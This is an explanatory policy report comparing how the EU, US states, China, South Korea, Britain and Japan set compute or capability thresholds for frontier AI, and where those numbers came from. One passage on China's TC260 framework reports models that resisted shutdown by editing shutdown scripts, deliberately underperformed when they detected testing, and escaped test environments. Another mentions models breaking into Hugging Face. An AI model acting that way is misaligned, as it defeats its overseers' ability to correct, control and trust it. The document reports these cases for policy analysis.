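New York and Illinois each have one provision that looks like a prohibition. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and contact people, but nothing about what the model can do. Neither Act lists any ground on which officials could refuse it. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000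 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers.

The filing could still be useful for a stricter law later. Each state will publish a list of the large developers that have filed. A legislature that wanted to make developers get permission, rather than only notify the state, would need to pass a new statute, but it would already have the register and the office to run it.

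### Federal law and the attempts to override the states

A danger line between rival powers has to be set by a country, but these laws were passed by three American states. California's SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The law is not designed to restrain American military use of advanced AI, which would worry a foreign government a great deal.

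As of December 2026, no federal statute requires a developer to publish a safety framework or report an incident because its model has crossed a compute threshold. In March 2026, Cooley described the states as acting in the absence of federal legislation, and the leading federal bill was still being rewritten at the end of November.

The federal government has increased its efforts to override state AI laws. Under a principle called preemption, a valid federal law displaces state laws that conflict with it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the main attempts over the past year. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for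 some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that treats some state AI laws as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation.

None of these is a statute, and the state frontier laws still stand. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the Commission has the power to cancel state law. Courts have not settled the matter. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, a different kind of law from SB 53. Colorado replaced the act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled, so federal pressure can matter even without a legal victory.

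Congress could override the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would bar new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws.

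Trahan's outline of 19 November instead proposes floor preemption, in which the federal law would override weaker state laws but keep those that protect people more. If the federal law required incident reports within 72 hours, for example, it might override California's 15-day deadline while the audits in Illinois continued. Broadband Breakfast says it is still unclear who would decide which law is more protective. The question passes to a House with a Democratic majority in January 2027.

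## Have China and other countries written down a line of their own?

South Korea has put a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP into national law, but China, Britain and Japan have no such threshold. China's main binding rules on AI depend on what a service does and whom it might influence. Its clearest warnings about loss of control appear in non-binding guidance.

### China's binding rules

China has no dedicated AI law in force, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*, so developers have to follow narrower rules. The most important for large language models are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies. They took effect on 15 August 2023, after officials significantly revised their first draft, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023).

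The Measures bind companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service can shape public opinion or mobilise society. This requirement does not depend on training compute, so a popular chatbot may have to go through the process even if it runs on a small, old model.

Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a model with 10^27 FLOP, keep it for its own research and have no duties under these Measures. Lawyers disagree about how far the EU's law covers internal models, but the Chinese exemption is explicit.

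Chinese regulators are willing to use numbers as triggers. In draft rules on chatbots that imitate human companions, they proposed a security assessment for any service with more than one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*. Launching or materially changing the human-like functions would also trigger an assessment. Counting users makes sense for a regulator worried about emotional dependence or public opinion, but not for one worried about loss of control.

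The Cybersecurity Law ranks higher than these rules because the national legislature enacted it. An amendment in force since 1 January 2026 added an article on AI, which commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure and to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article created no new legal requirements, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes its main importance as giving later AI regulations a basis in statute.

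### The AI law that China has yet to draft

China may still adopt a comprehensive AI law. Its legislature, the National People's Congress, put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500. In July 2026, officials from the state's economic planning agency said they were advancing the legislation, according to MLex's *China targets AI infrastructure bottlenecks, pushes AI law under new 5-year plan* (2026).

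Two legal scholars, Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin, wrote that month in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) that China would probably regulate particular sectors and problems first, then move to a national law once conditions allow. They want that law to set "clear safety red lines" while leaving room for experiments, but they don't say where the lines should go. Most of their priorities for the next three to five years concern other things, such as the circulation of data and computing power, and who is liable for harm.

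By early November, Chinese officials were preparing safety standards for AI from development to deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of news reports. The planned legislation would also cover data, computing power and algorithms, so compute could yet become a legal trigger in China. The reports gave no figure or timetable. On 6 November the legislature's standing committee ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). That gives China an international forum for discussing limits on AI, but the ratification did not set any.

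Chinese scholars have written draft laws. A group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a Model Artificial Intelligence Law that would create a dedicated regulator, set separate duties for foundation models and require licences for high-risk AI activities. The licences are most relevant here because they would set a point at which a developer must stop unless it has permission.

Professors at several Chinese universities drafted another version, which Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* presented as suggestions from scholars. The draft lists situations in which developers, providers or users would be liable for misuse. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) adds that the draft pays special attention to a category called "critical AI". More expert drafts followed in the autumn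 of 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. These drafts influence debate, and some of the people who wrote them may advise the government, but the drafts are not binding and do not represent Chinese policy.

### Official warnings without legal force

China's most detailed official account of dangerous AI comes from a standards committee, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). The committee published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the second version introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes that version as "not a binding regulatory document".

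The third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework appeared on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies helped to write it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. It is still guidance from a standards committee, but the regulator's involvement makes it better evidence of official thinking than a scholars' draft.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) grades risk by where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Safeguards should match the grade. Compute isn't one of the criteria. The level of intelligence comes closest to a capability threshold, but because the setting and the number of users also count, the same model could presumably have a higher grade in a power station than in a video game.

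TC260 cites industry reports of AI behaviour that worries it. Some models refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script to keep running. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. Some broke out of their isolated test environments into real outside systems to get better scores. The committee also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that the speed and direction of progress might exceed what people can foresee and control.

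Its response is a principle that AI must always stay under human control. It calls for China to guard a "safety bottom line" against risks that include threats to human survival, and to study international norms for catastrophic risk. The same fear lies behind danger lines, but this bottom line has no measurement attached, so neither a Chinese developer nor a foreign government could tell from the principle when a model had crossed it.

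The same TC260 document calls promoting AI innovation the first priority. It also lists foreign export controls on chips and software among the safety risks, because they could cut off China's supply. American proposals, by contrast, often treat scarce computing power as a way to restrain AI.

Other parts of the Chinese state seem less worried. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, published a report on AI safety in November 2025. It ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority for governance, according to AI Safety in China. The report came out ten months before TC260's latest version, and official views may have shifted in between.

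When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he said that AI must stay under human control. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow down (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). China's foreign ministry had dismissed American executives' calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". So Chinese leaders publicly accept that people could lose control of AI, but they have not named a point at which anyone should stop.

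### Red and yellow lines from a Shanghai laboratory

The Chinese document that most resembles a danger line is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI and the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

Its yellow lines are early-warning signs, and its red lines mark risks that the developer should not tolerate. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model as usual and keep monitoring it. Between the two lines, it needs stronger safeguards and should control who can use the model. Above the red line, it should suspend development, deployment or both.

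The red line is a stopping threshold based on capability, so it is much closer to a danger line than any compute threshold in Europe or the United States. But it is a voluntary policy, and the Chinese state has not adopted it as law. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on LessWrong, also does not count the Shanghai laboratory as a frontier developer. If that is right, the policy does not cover the Chinese companies most likely to build a dangerous model first.

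The essay describes those companies' safety and transparency practices as worse than those of Elon Musk's xAI. An anonymous source had claimed that DeepSeek privately tests its models for dangerous capabilities. The author puts the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests of this kind at less than one in five, and objects to keeping any such testing secret. The author also suggests that a Chinese law at least as strong as California's might help bring the United States back to negotiations.

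Concordia AI also runs a platform that tracks the risks of leading models. In August 2026 it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a "key threshold". Crossing that threshold places no legal duty on a model's developer.

### South Korea's threshold

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. The Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The science ministry set the threshold for "high-performance AI" at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Operators of such systems may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life, and report on how they have done so. These duties apply to developers that continue their work, so the Korean figure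 is a coverage threshold.

The Act has separate rules for "high-impact" AI, a category based on what a system is used for, such as decisions that affect people's rights. A system in both categories has to meet both sets of duties.

According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the decree leaves further details to ministerial notices and non-binding guidelines. In the draft notice on safety, the ministry combined the compute figure with risk-based criteria. Baker Botts describes the combination once as a compute threshold and additional criteria, and once as a compute threshold or some other designation. If a system has to meet both tests, some models above 10^26 FLOP have no extra duties. If either is enough, officials can apply the duties to dangerous models below the figure, as the European Commission can.

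*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that Korean officials called the safety duties a world first. The EU's duties had already applied for five months and California's for three weeks, but the claim is fair if it refers only to individual countries. That makes Korea the clearest example of a nation with its own compute threshold. But the government chose its number partly with the American figure of 10^26 in mind, so the fact that the two match is poor evidence that Korean officials independently judged danger to begin there.

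Foreign readers can misread even a published figure. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* mistakes the threshold, a total of 10^26 operations for a training run, for a speed of 10^26 operations per second. A large company could reach that total, but the speed would require about 100 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips running at their peak, far more than any developer could obtain.

### The United Kingdom and Japan

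The United Kingdom has not published a legal figure that a rival could read as its danger line, though its officials may know more than most governments about what new models can do. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release by agreement with their developers, who have no statutory duty to submit them (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). This arrangement has no number to go out of date, but a company could stop cooperating. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still classed Britain's code of practice for frontier AI as emerging and non-statutory.

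Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, sets no compute threshold and no penalties. Its main purpose is to encourage AI research and use. It calls for companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate harmful uses and give guidance.

### Where the lines match

| Place | Written line | Legal force | What should happen above it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
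| European Union | More than 10^25 FLOP | Law | Risk assessment, incident reports, security |
| California | More than 10^26 FLOP | State law | Public reports, incident reports |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 FLOP | National law | Risk management, user protection |
| China, TC260 | Grades of risk | Guidance | Safeguards to match the grade |
| China, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Red lines for four dangers | Voluntary policy | Suspension of development or release |
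| United Kingdom | No statutory number | None | Testing by agreement |
| Japan | No compute threshold | None | No special duties |

South Korea and California have the most similar thresholds, with the same unit and almost the same number. A developer planning a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP could expect to cross both. But South Korea is an American ally, and the two countries have little need to deter each other from building superintelligence.

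Neither the United States nor China has written a danger line into its national statutes. The American figure is in the laws of individual states. China's binding rules contain no corresponding figure, and its red lines for dangerous capabilities come from a laboratory.

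## Where did the numbers come from, and who can change them?

The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP both date from the last months of 2023. Belfield estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The EU's threshold, 10^25, was half that, so it covered the best model of the day. The American threshold, 10^26, was five times GPT-4's estimated compute and covered no model that a company had released. The drafters of both texts treated their numbers as starting points for officials to revise. Three years later nobody has revised either, although President Trump has revoked the order in which 10^26 first appeared.

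### A placeholder in Washington

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its drafters first defined a "dual-use foundation model" in words, as one that performed very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Such tasks included helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Companies developing these models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, their measures to protect the model's parameters, and its safety test results.

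The order also needed a trigger that companies could check before training. Biden instructed the commerce secretary to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until the secretary did so, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea now use this interim threshold.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the interim figure was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure of 10^26. The drafters evidently thought that the amount of compute that marked danger depended on the kind of model. For data centres, they set the figure at a cluster capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

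The order does not include a derivation for any of these figures. The government probably chose 10^26 because it exempted every existing product but could still be expected to trigger reports on the next generation. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule with the same threshold. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. By most public estimates, no company had released a model above the threshold by then.

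The federal government used 10^26 a second time in a rule aimed directly at rivals. In January 2025, in Biden's last days in office, the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and some models. A company would have needed a licence to send abroad the parameters of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more, and officials would normally have refused one for China. The rule exempted open models, whose parameters anyone could download, and closed models less powerful than the best open one. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved, without officials having to choose a new number.

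This rule was the closest the United States came to using a compute threshold in its dealings with a rival, but its purpose was to keep China from getting powerful models. It did not limit what American companies could train. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

Since then the White House has relied on requests. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes a June 2026 order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) objects that the order provides the framework for a workable system but does not make it mandatory. Another order, on "super intelligence", followed on 29 September, together with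 an industry accord. At the launch the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

An official could change either federal number without Congress, which made the numbers easy to adjust but also let the next administration abolish them. The executive order lasted less than fifteen months and the diffusion rule about four.

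### A bargain in Brussels

The European threshold arose from an argument about whether to regulate general-purpose models at all. The European Commission's 2021 proposal mostly covered particular uses of AI. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 for duties on every provider of a foundation model. In November, France, Germany and Italy responded with a joint paper that favoured codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. France and Germany each had a young AI company to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively.

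In December 2023, the negotiators agreed on the Act's two tiers of duties and on a compute threshold to decide who went into the upper one. The Commission explained in its published questions and answers on the deal that the threshold of 10^25 covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The models that European companies had released by then were well below it.

The deal gave Parliament binding rules for the most powerful models and kept the governments' own companies out of the upper tier for the time being. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered no known model and given Parliament little, while a much lower one would have come uncomfortably close to covering Mistral's models. President Macron still criticized the deal, warning that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer invented.

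The Commission also gave a technical reason: nobody yet understood the capabilities of models above 10^25 well enough, and such models could pose systemic risks. This is a reason to watch them closely, but it doesn't show that danger begins at 10^25. Recital 111 of the Act describes compute as one of the relevant approximations for capability and calls the threshold "initial".

### California bargained over everything except the number

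State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the forerunner of California's present law, in February 2024, and took its threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order. His first draft covered models trained with that much compute in 2024 and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as those. The second clause would have kept the capability threshold roughly constant as training methods improved. Legislators dropped that clause and added a test that is easier to apply, so that the bill covered a new model only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million.

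The two tests initially set nearly the same threshold. Training with 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips at half their peak speed, which comes to $112 million at $2 an hour. If the price fell to $1, the same run would cost $56 million and the bill would no longer cover it. A developer would then need about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP to reach $100 million, so cheaper chips would have raised the effective threshold without a vote.

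Under the California bill, a state agency would have reset the compute figure by regulation from 2027. A new board would have had to approve the regulations before they took effect, according to the digest in the California Legislature's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*.

SB 1047 would have required far more of developers than the present law does. *SB 53* (2025), a July 2025 analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the main duties. Developers would have needed a safety protocol before they started training, the ability to shut the model down, and outside audits. They could not have released or used a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. SB 1047 therefore used a compute threshold to determine which models it covered and a risk threshold to determine when developers had to stop.

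Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted a framework that could "keep pace with the technology itself". Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and no mechanism for adjusting it automatically. The two bills differ in how much they demand of developers above that threshold.

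SB 53 did have an adjustment mechanism in the version of July 2025. Until 2027 it would have covered developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and after that the attorney general could redefine the group every year by regulation. The attorney general would have had to consider:

- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards;
- the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and governments;
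- whether developers could tell before training that the law would cover them;
- how simple the test was;
- whether outsiders could verify the result.

This power was limited. If the attorney general concluded that poorer developers, or those well behind the frontier, could create substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general could only report this to the Legislature. Bringing those developers under the law required a new statute, so the regulations would still have applied only to wealthy developers near the frontier, even where officials believed that the danger came from others.

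The committee then added a revenue test of $100 million to spare smaller start-ups. By September, legislators had raised it to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis of *SB 53* (2025), dated 11 September, presents these changes as ways to meet opponents' concerns. The many other concessions it lists include dropping the audits due from 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limiting some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. But legislators also broadened the definition of catastrophe, lowering its threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

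The change in the revenue test moved companies between groups. A developer with revenue of $300 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had the full set of duties in July but only the lighter set in September. A developer with a model above the same threshold but revenue of $50 million would have gone from no duties to the lighter set, which legislators created when they changed the revenue test.

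None of this touched 10^26. In two years American officials and legislators attached four quite different consequences to the same number:

| Measure | What 10^26 triggered | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Private reports to the federal government | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, no release at unreasonable risk | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
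| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | A licence to export closed models | The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Public reports and incident reports | In force |

American legislators kept reusing the familiar figure of 10^26 and put their effort into deciding what should happen above it and who should be exempt. A foreign analyst would be wrong to read the figure's persistence as a settled American judgement about danger.

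### California's review and its November 2026 proposals

In place of the attorney general's power, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to advise the Legislature each year on whether to redefine the models and developers the law covers. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the register entry, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists none as filed. The department can only advise, so to change the number, the Legislature has to pass a bill and the governor has to sign it.

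Political pressure came before the first review. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had opposed, after its models broke into Hugging Face. Newsom then ordered new safety plans on 18 September 2026, two years after vetoing tougher rules, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026).

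The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to examine at least four ideas, which did not include changing the compute threshold: independent verifiers stationed inside large developers' laboratories, independent checks on the documents developers must file, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would include recent losses of control. Legislators had narrowed that definition only a year earlier.

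The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), gives its main proposals. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, which now largely write their own. Independent bodies would test and verify models during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for containing a model and shutting it down. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown.

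The report also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This goes well beyond SB 1047. If legislators adopted it, California would have authority to halt a dangerous system and to limit one of the most feared routes to losing control of AI, which is much closer to a danger line than anything in SB 53.

None of the proposals that the governor's office highlighted would change the 10^26 compute threshold. An emergency would trigger the shutdown power, and the cap would apply to research on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Standards for all AI companies might make the threshold less important, since companies below it could also have duties. The RSI cap would still need a measure, which might again be compute. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a limit on the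 percentage of a company's compute that it may use for research and development. That percentage would be measured over time, so no single training run would show whether the company had broken the limit.

The next governor will decide on these recommendations. Hashim and colleagues report that Xavier Becerra, elected to succeed Newsom, has promised to work with the Legislature from January to put them into law. Ziosi, Singer and their co-writers, in a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

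### The European review

The Commission was already planning to update its threshold before the duties attached to it began. Three days before they took effect, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief governments that September on its plans. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies. Experts including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, along with a way to rebut the classification.

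Article 51(3) requires the Commission to keep the threshold up to date, which it can do by delegated act without reopening the whole law. Parliament, by a majority of its members, or the Council of national governments, by a qualified majority, can block such an act within three months, or six if they extend the period. France and Germany could therefore press for a change, but they could not make one themselves, and the two of them alone could not block one.

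The Commission has no deadline to act. An internal note from early 2026 made the threshold review one of the year's priorities but gave lower priority to further work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Those criteria were supposed to supplement the compute figure, so the delay left the Commission more dependent on that figure.

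By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating the 10^25 threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross it in the following months, compared with the two the Commission had named in 2023.

Parliament and the Council could have changed the number themselves when they amended the AI Act in July 2026, but as of December 2026 the European figure is still 10^25. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made what its preamble calls "targeted amendments" to ease the Act's implementation. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the eight main changes, including later deadlines for high-risk systems, a ban on "nudifier" apps and lighter requirements for companies with fewer than 750 employees, but no change to the compute threshold. The omission is only weak evidence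 that lawmakers were content with the threshold, because the Commission had said a year earlier that it preferred to keep it separate from its simplification of digital rules.

People can agree that a threshold is out of date and still disagree about which way to move it. A threshold meant to pick out the few most advanced models has to rise as developers use more compute, while one meant to mark a fixed level of capability has to fall as algorithmic efficiency improves. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute of leading models quadruples every year and that efficiency doubles. After three years, a threshold of 10^25 would have to rise to 6.4 × 10^26 for the first purpose or fall to 1.25 × 10^24 for the second, a difference of a factor of about 500.

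The Act leans towards raising the threshold, since it ties it to the state of the art. France and Germany also wanted it raised, for commercial reasons. But raising it would release some companies from duties to assess risks and secure their models, in a year when models had broken out of test environments. The Commission had only just gained the power to enforce those duties, so leaving the threshold alone was its easiest course.

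### The American quarrel over 10^25

In October 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser in 2025, attacked a draft federal safety bill that he attributed to Anthropic. The draft would count models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, as frontier models. "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" he asked in a post that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks allowed that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups.

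His arithmetic looks right. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million, which many well-funded start-ups can afford, and the price keeps falling. A threshold that stays at 10^25 will cover more companies every year. It already no longer marks the frontier, if "frontier" means the handful of leading companies.

Anthropic had explained its own concern a year earlier, when it endorsed SB 53. It called 10^26 an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall outside it. A lower number reduces that risk. On this view, missing a dangerous model could do much more harm than the extra paperwork from covering a few harmless ones. The argument is stronger when the duties are light or when a second test, such as a revenue test like California's, exempts small companies. The state's history suggests that federal negotiators might compromise by keeping a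 low compute threshold and bargaining over company size.

Sacks and Anthropic disagree partly because they want to use the number for different purposes. Sacks wants it to identify leading companies, while Anthropic is more worried that the law would miss powerful models, whoever builds them. Neither position comes with evidence that catastrophe becomes possible at 10^25 or 10^26.

### Settled, or only stuck?

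Critics say these numbers preserve an old compromise, and in the EU they are largely right. Negotiators chose a figure that separated two American models from Europe's own, and three years later the same figure is used to classify tens of models that did not exist at the time. The Commission can soften the result by exempting a model above the threshold or designating one below it. But each decision takes work, and a growing number of models need one.

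The defence of keeping thresholds stable is that developers need to know the rules before they spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run. Three of the five considerations in California's abandoned rule-making power addressed this need: early knowledge, simplicity, and a result that outsiders can verify. An official who changed the threshold every few months would leave developers unsure of the rules and make it harder for a foreign government to keep up.

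Developers should get advance notice of a threshold, but it can change and still be predictable. A law could set 10^25 FLOP for one year, 2 × 10^25 for the next and 4 × 10^25 for the year after, and every developer could plan accordingly. The EU's arrangement is less predictable than either a schedule or a fixed number, because companies know that the Commission is supposed to change the threshold but not when it will or by how much. A schedule is difficult to set because lawmakers would first have to agree on what the threshold is for.

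California's threshold has been stable mainly because hardly anyone with power over it has contested it. Trade groups had more to gain from contesting the revenue test, the penalties and the audits, and they won concessions on all three. The European threshold has been stable even though some governments and experts want it changed and the Commission has the power and the duty to change it. At the federal level in the United States, disagreement has produced no statutory threshold.

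A rival that reads only the statutes sees two unchanged figures and may take both for firm positions. If it plans to rely on them, it needs to know why each has stayed the same. A figure that nobody contests will probably survive an election, but one held in place by deadlock can change sharply as soon as the deadlock ends, even if the government's view of the danger does not. California's first annual review is due on 1 January 2027. If the Department of Technology recommends keeping 10^26 and explains why, the state will for the first time have given its own reasons for a figure it inherited from a revoked order.

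## Does training compute measure danger?

Among models built at about the same time, those trained with more compute are usually more capable, so compute is a sensible way to choose which models to examine. But compute does not measure danger, and a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide over time. By 2026, some models at the frontier of AI had been trained with less compute than California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

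### The case for counting operations

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the early case for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), arguing that it is the most suitable measure for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a regulator's attention. More training compute tends to make a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. Like Belfield, they also value compute because developers can estimate it before training starts.

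Experiments support the link between compute and general capability. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained over 400 language models and fitted a formula for their loss. Loss measures how far a model's predictions of the next token are from the real text, so lower is better. If a developer divides its compute well between parameters and training data, their fit implies roughly

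L ≈ 1.69 + k × C^(−0.15)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and k is a constant. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is never fully predictable. Ten times more compute cuts the rest by about 30%, since 10^(−0.15) is about 0.7. A developer can therefore forecast fairly well how much a larger training run will improve a model's predictions.

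Loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, with no sudden change at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. A model's loss also doesn't indicate whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They would use it only as an initial filter to select models for closer study, and would base precautions on evaluations of those models.

For that first step, most alternatives to compute are worse. Nobody knows how many users a model will have until it is on the market. A parameter count leaves out the training data, although a model trained on 15 trillion tokens will usually be much better than one of the same size trained on one trillion. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* finds compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on the cost of building a model, but recommends combining it with other measures for most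 purposes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that governments can restrict access to compute through export controls and licences, which is much harder to do with an algorithm.

In Ansari's judgement, the most technical defence of the European threshold is a study by Erben and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The study proposes ways to define, measure and update the training compute that counts towards the threshold. Although it defends the approach, it recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically.

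### Hooker's objections

In 2024, Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, published the best-known critique of compute thresholds, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She concluded that they were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

Hooker points to small models that beat much larger ones. An institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters, in 2023. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed it the following year with 8 billion. The gap in compute is smaller than the gap in parameters because Meta used more training data. Falcon's 3.5 trillion tokens imply about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and Llama's 15 trillion imply about 7.2 × 10^23, or about a fifth as much.

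She also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. A formula for loss describes average performance on text, but regulators worry about particular abilities, such as finding flaws in software. A model might acquire such an ability well before or well after its loss reaches a given value. If so, nobody can justify 10^25 or 10^26 as the point where the risk changes, and the lawmakers who chose those numbers did not seriously try to justify them.

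Heim and Koessler's case for using compute as a filter holds up against much of this criticism. A filter doesn't have to predict particular abilities, as long as it catches the models that most need testing. Falcon and Llama also came out about seven months apart, so Hooker's examples count most against a threshold that stays the same for years, which is the kind a rival would want as a danger line.

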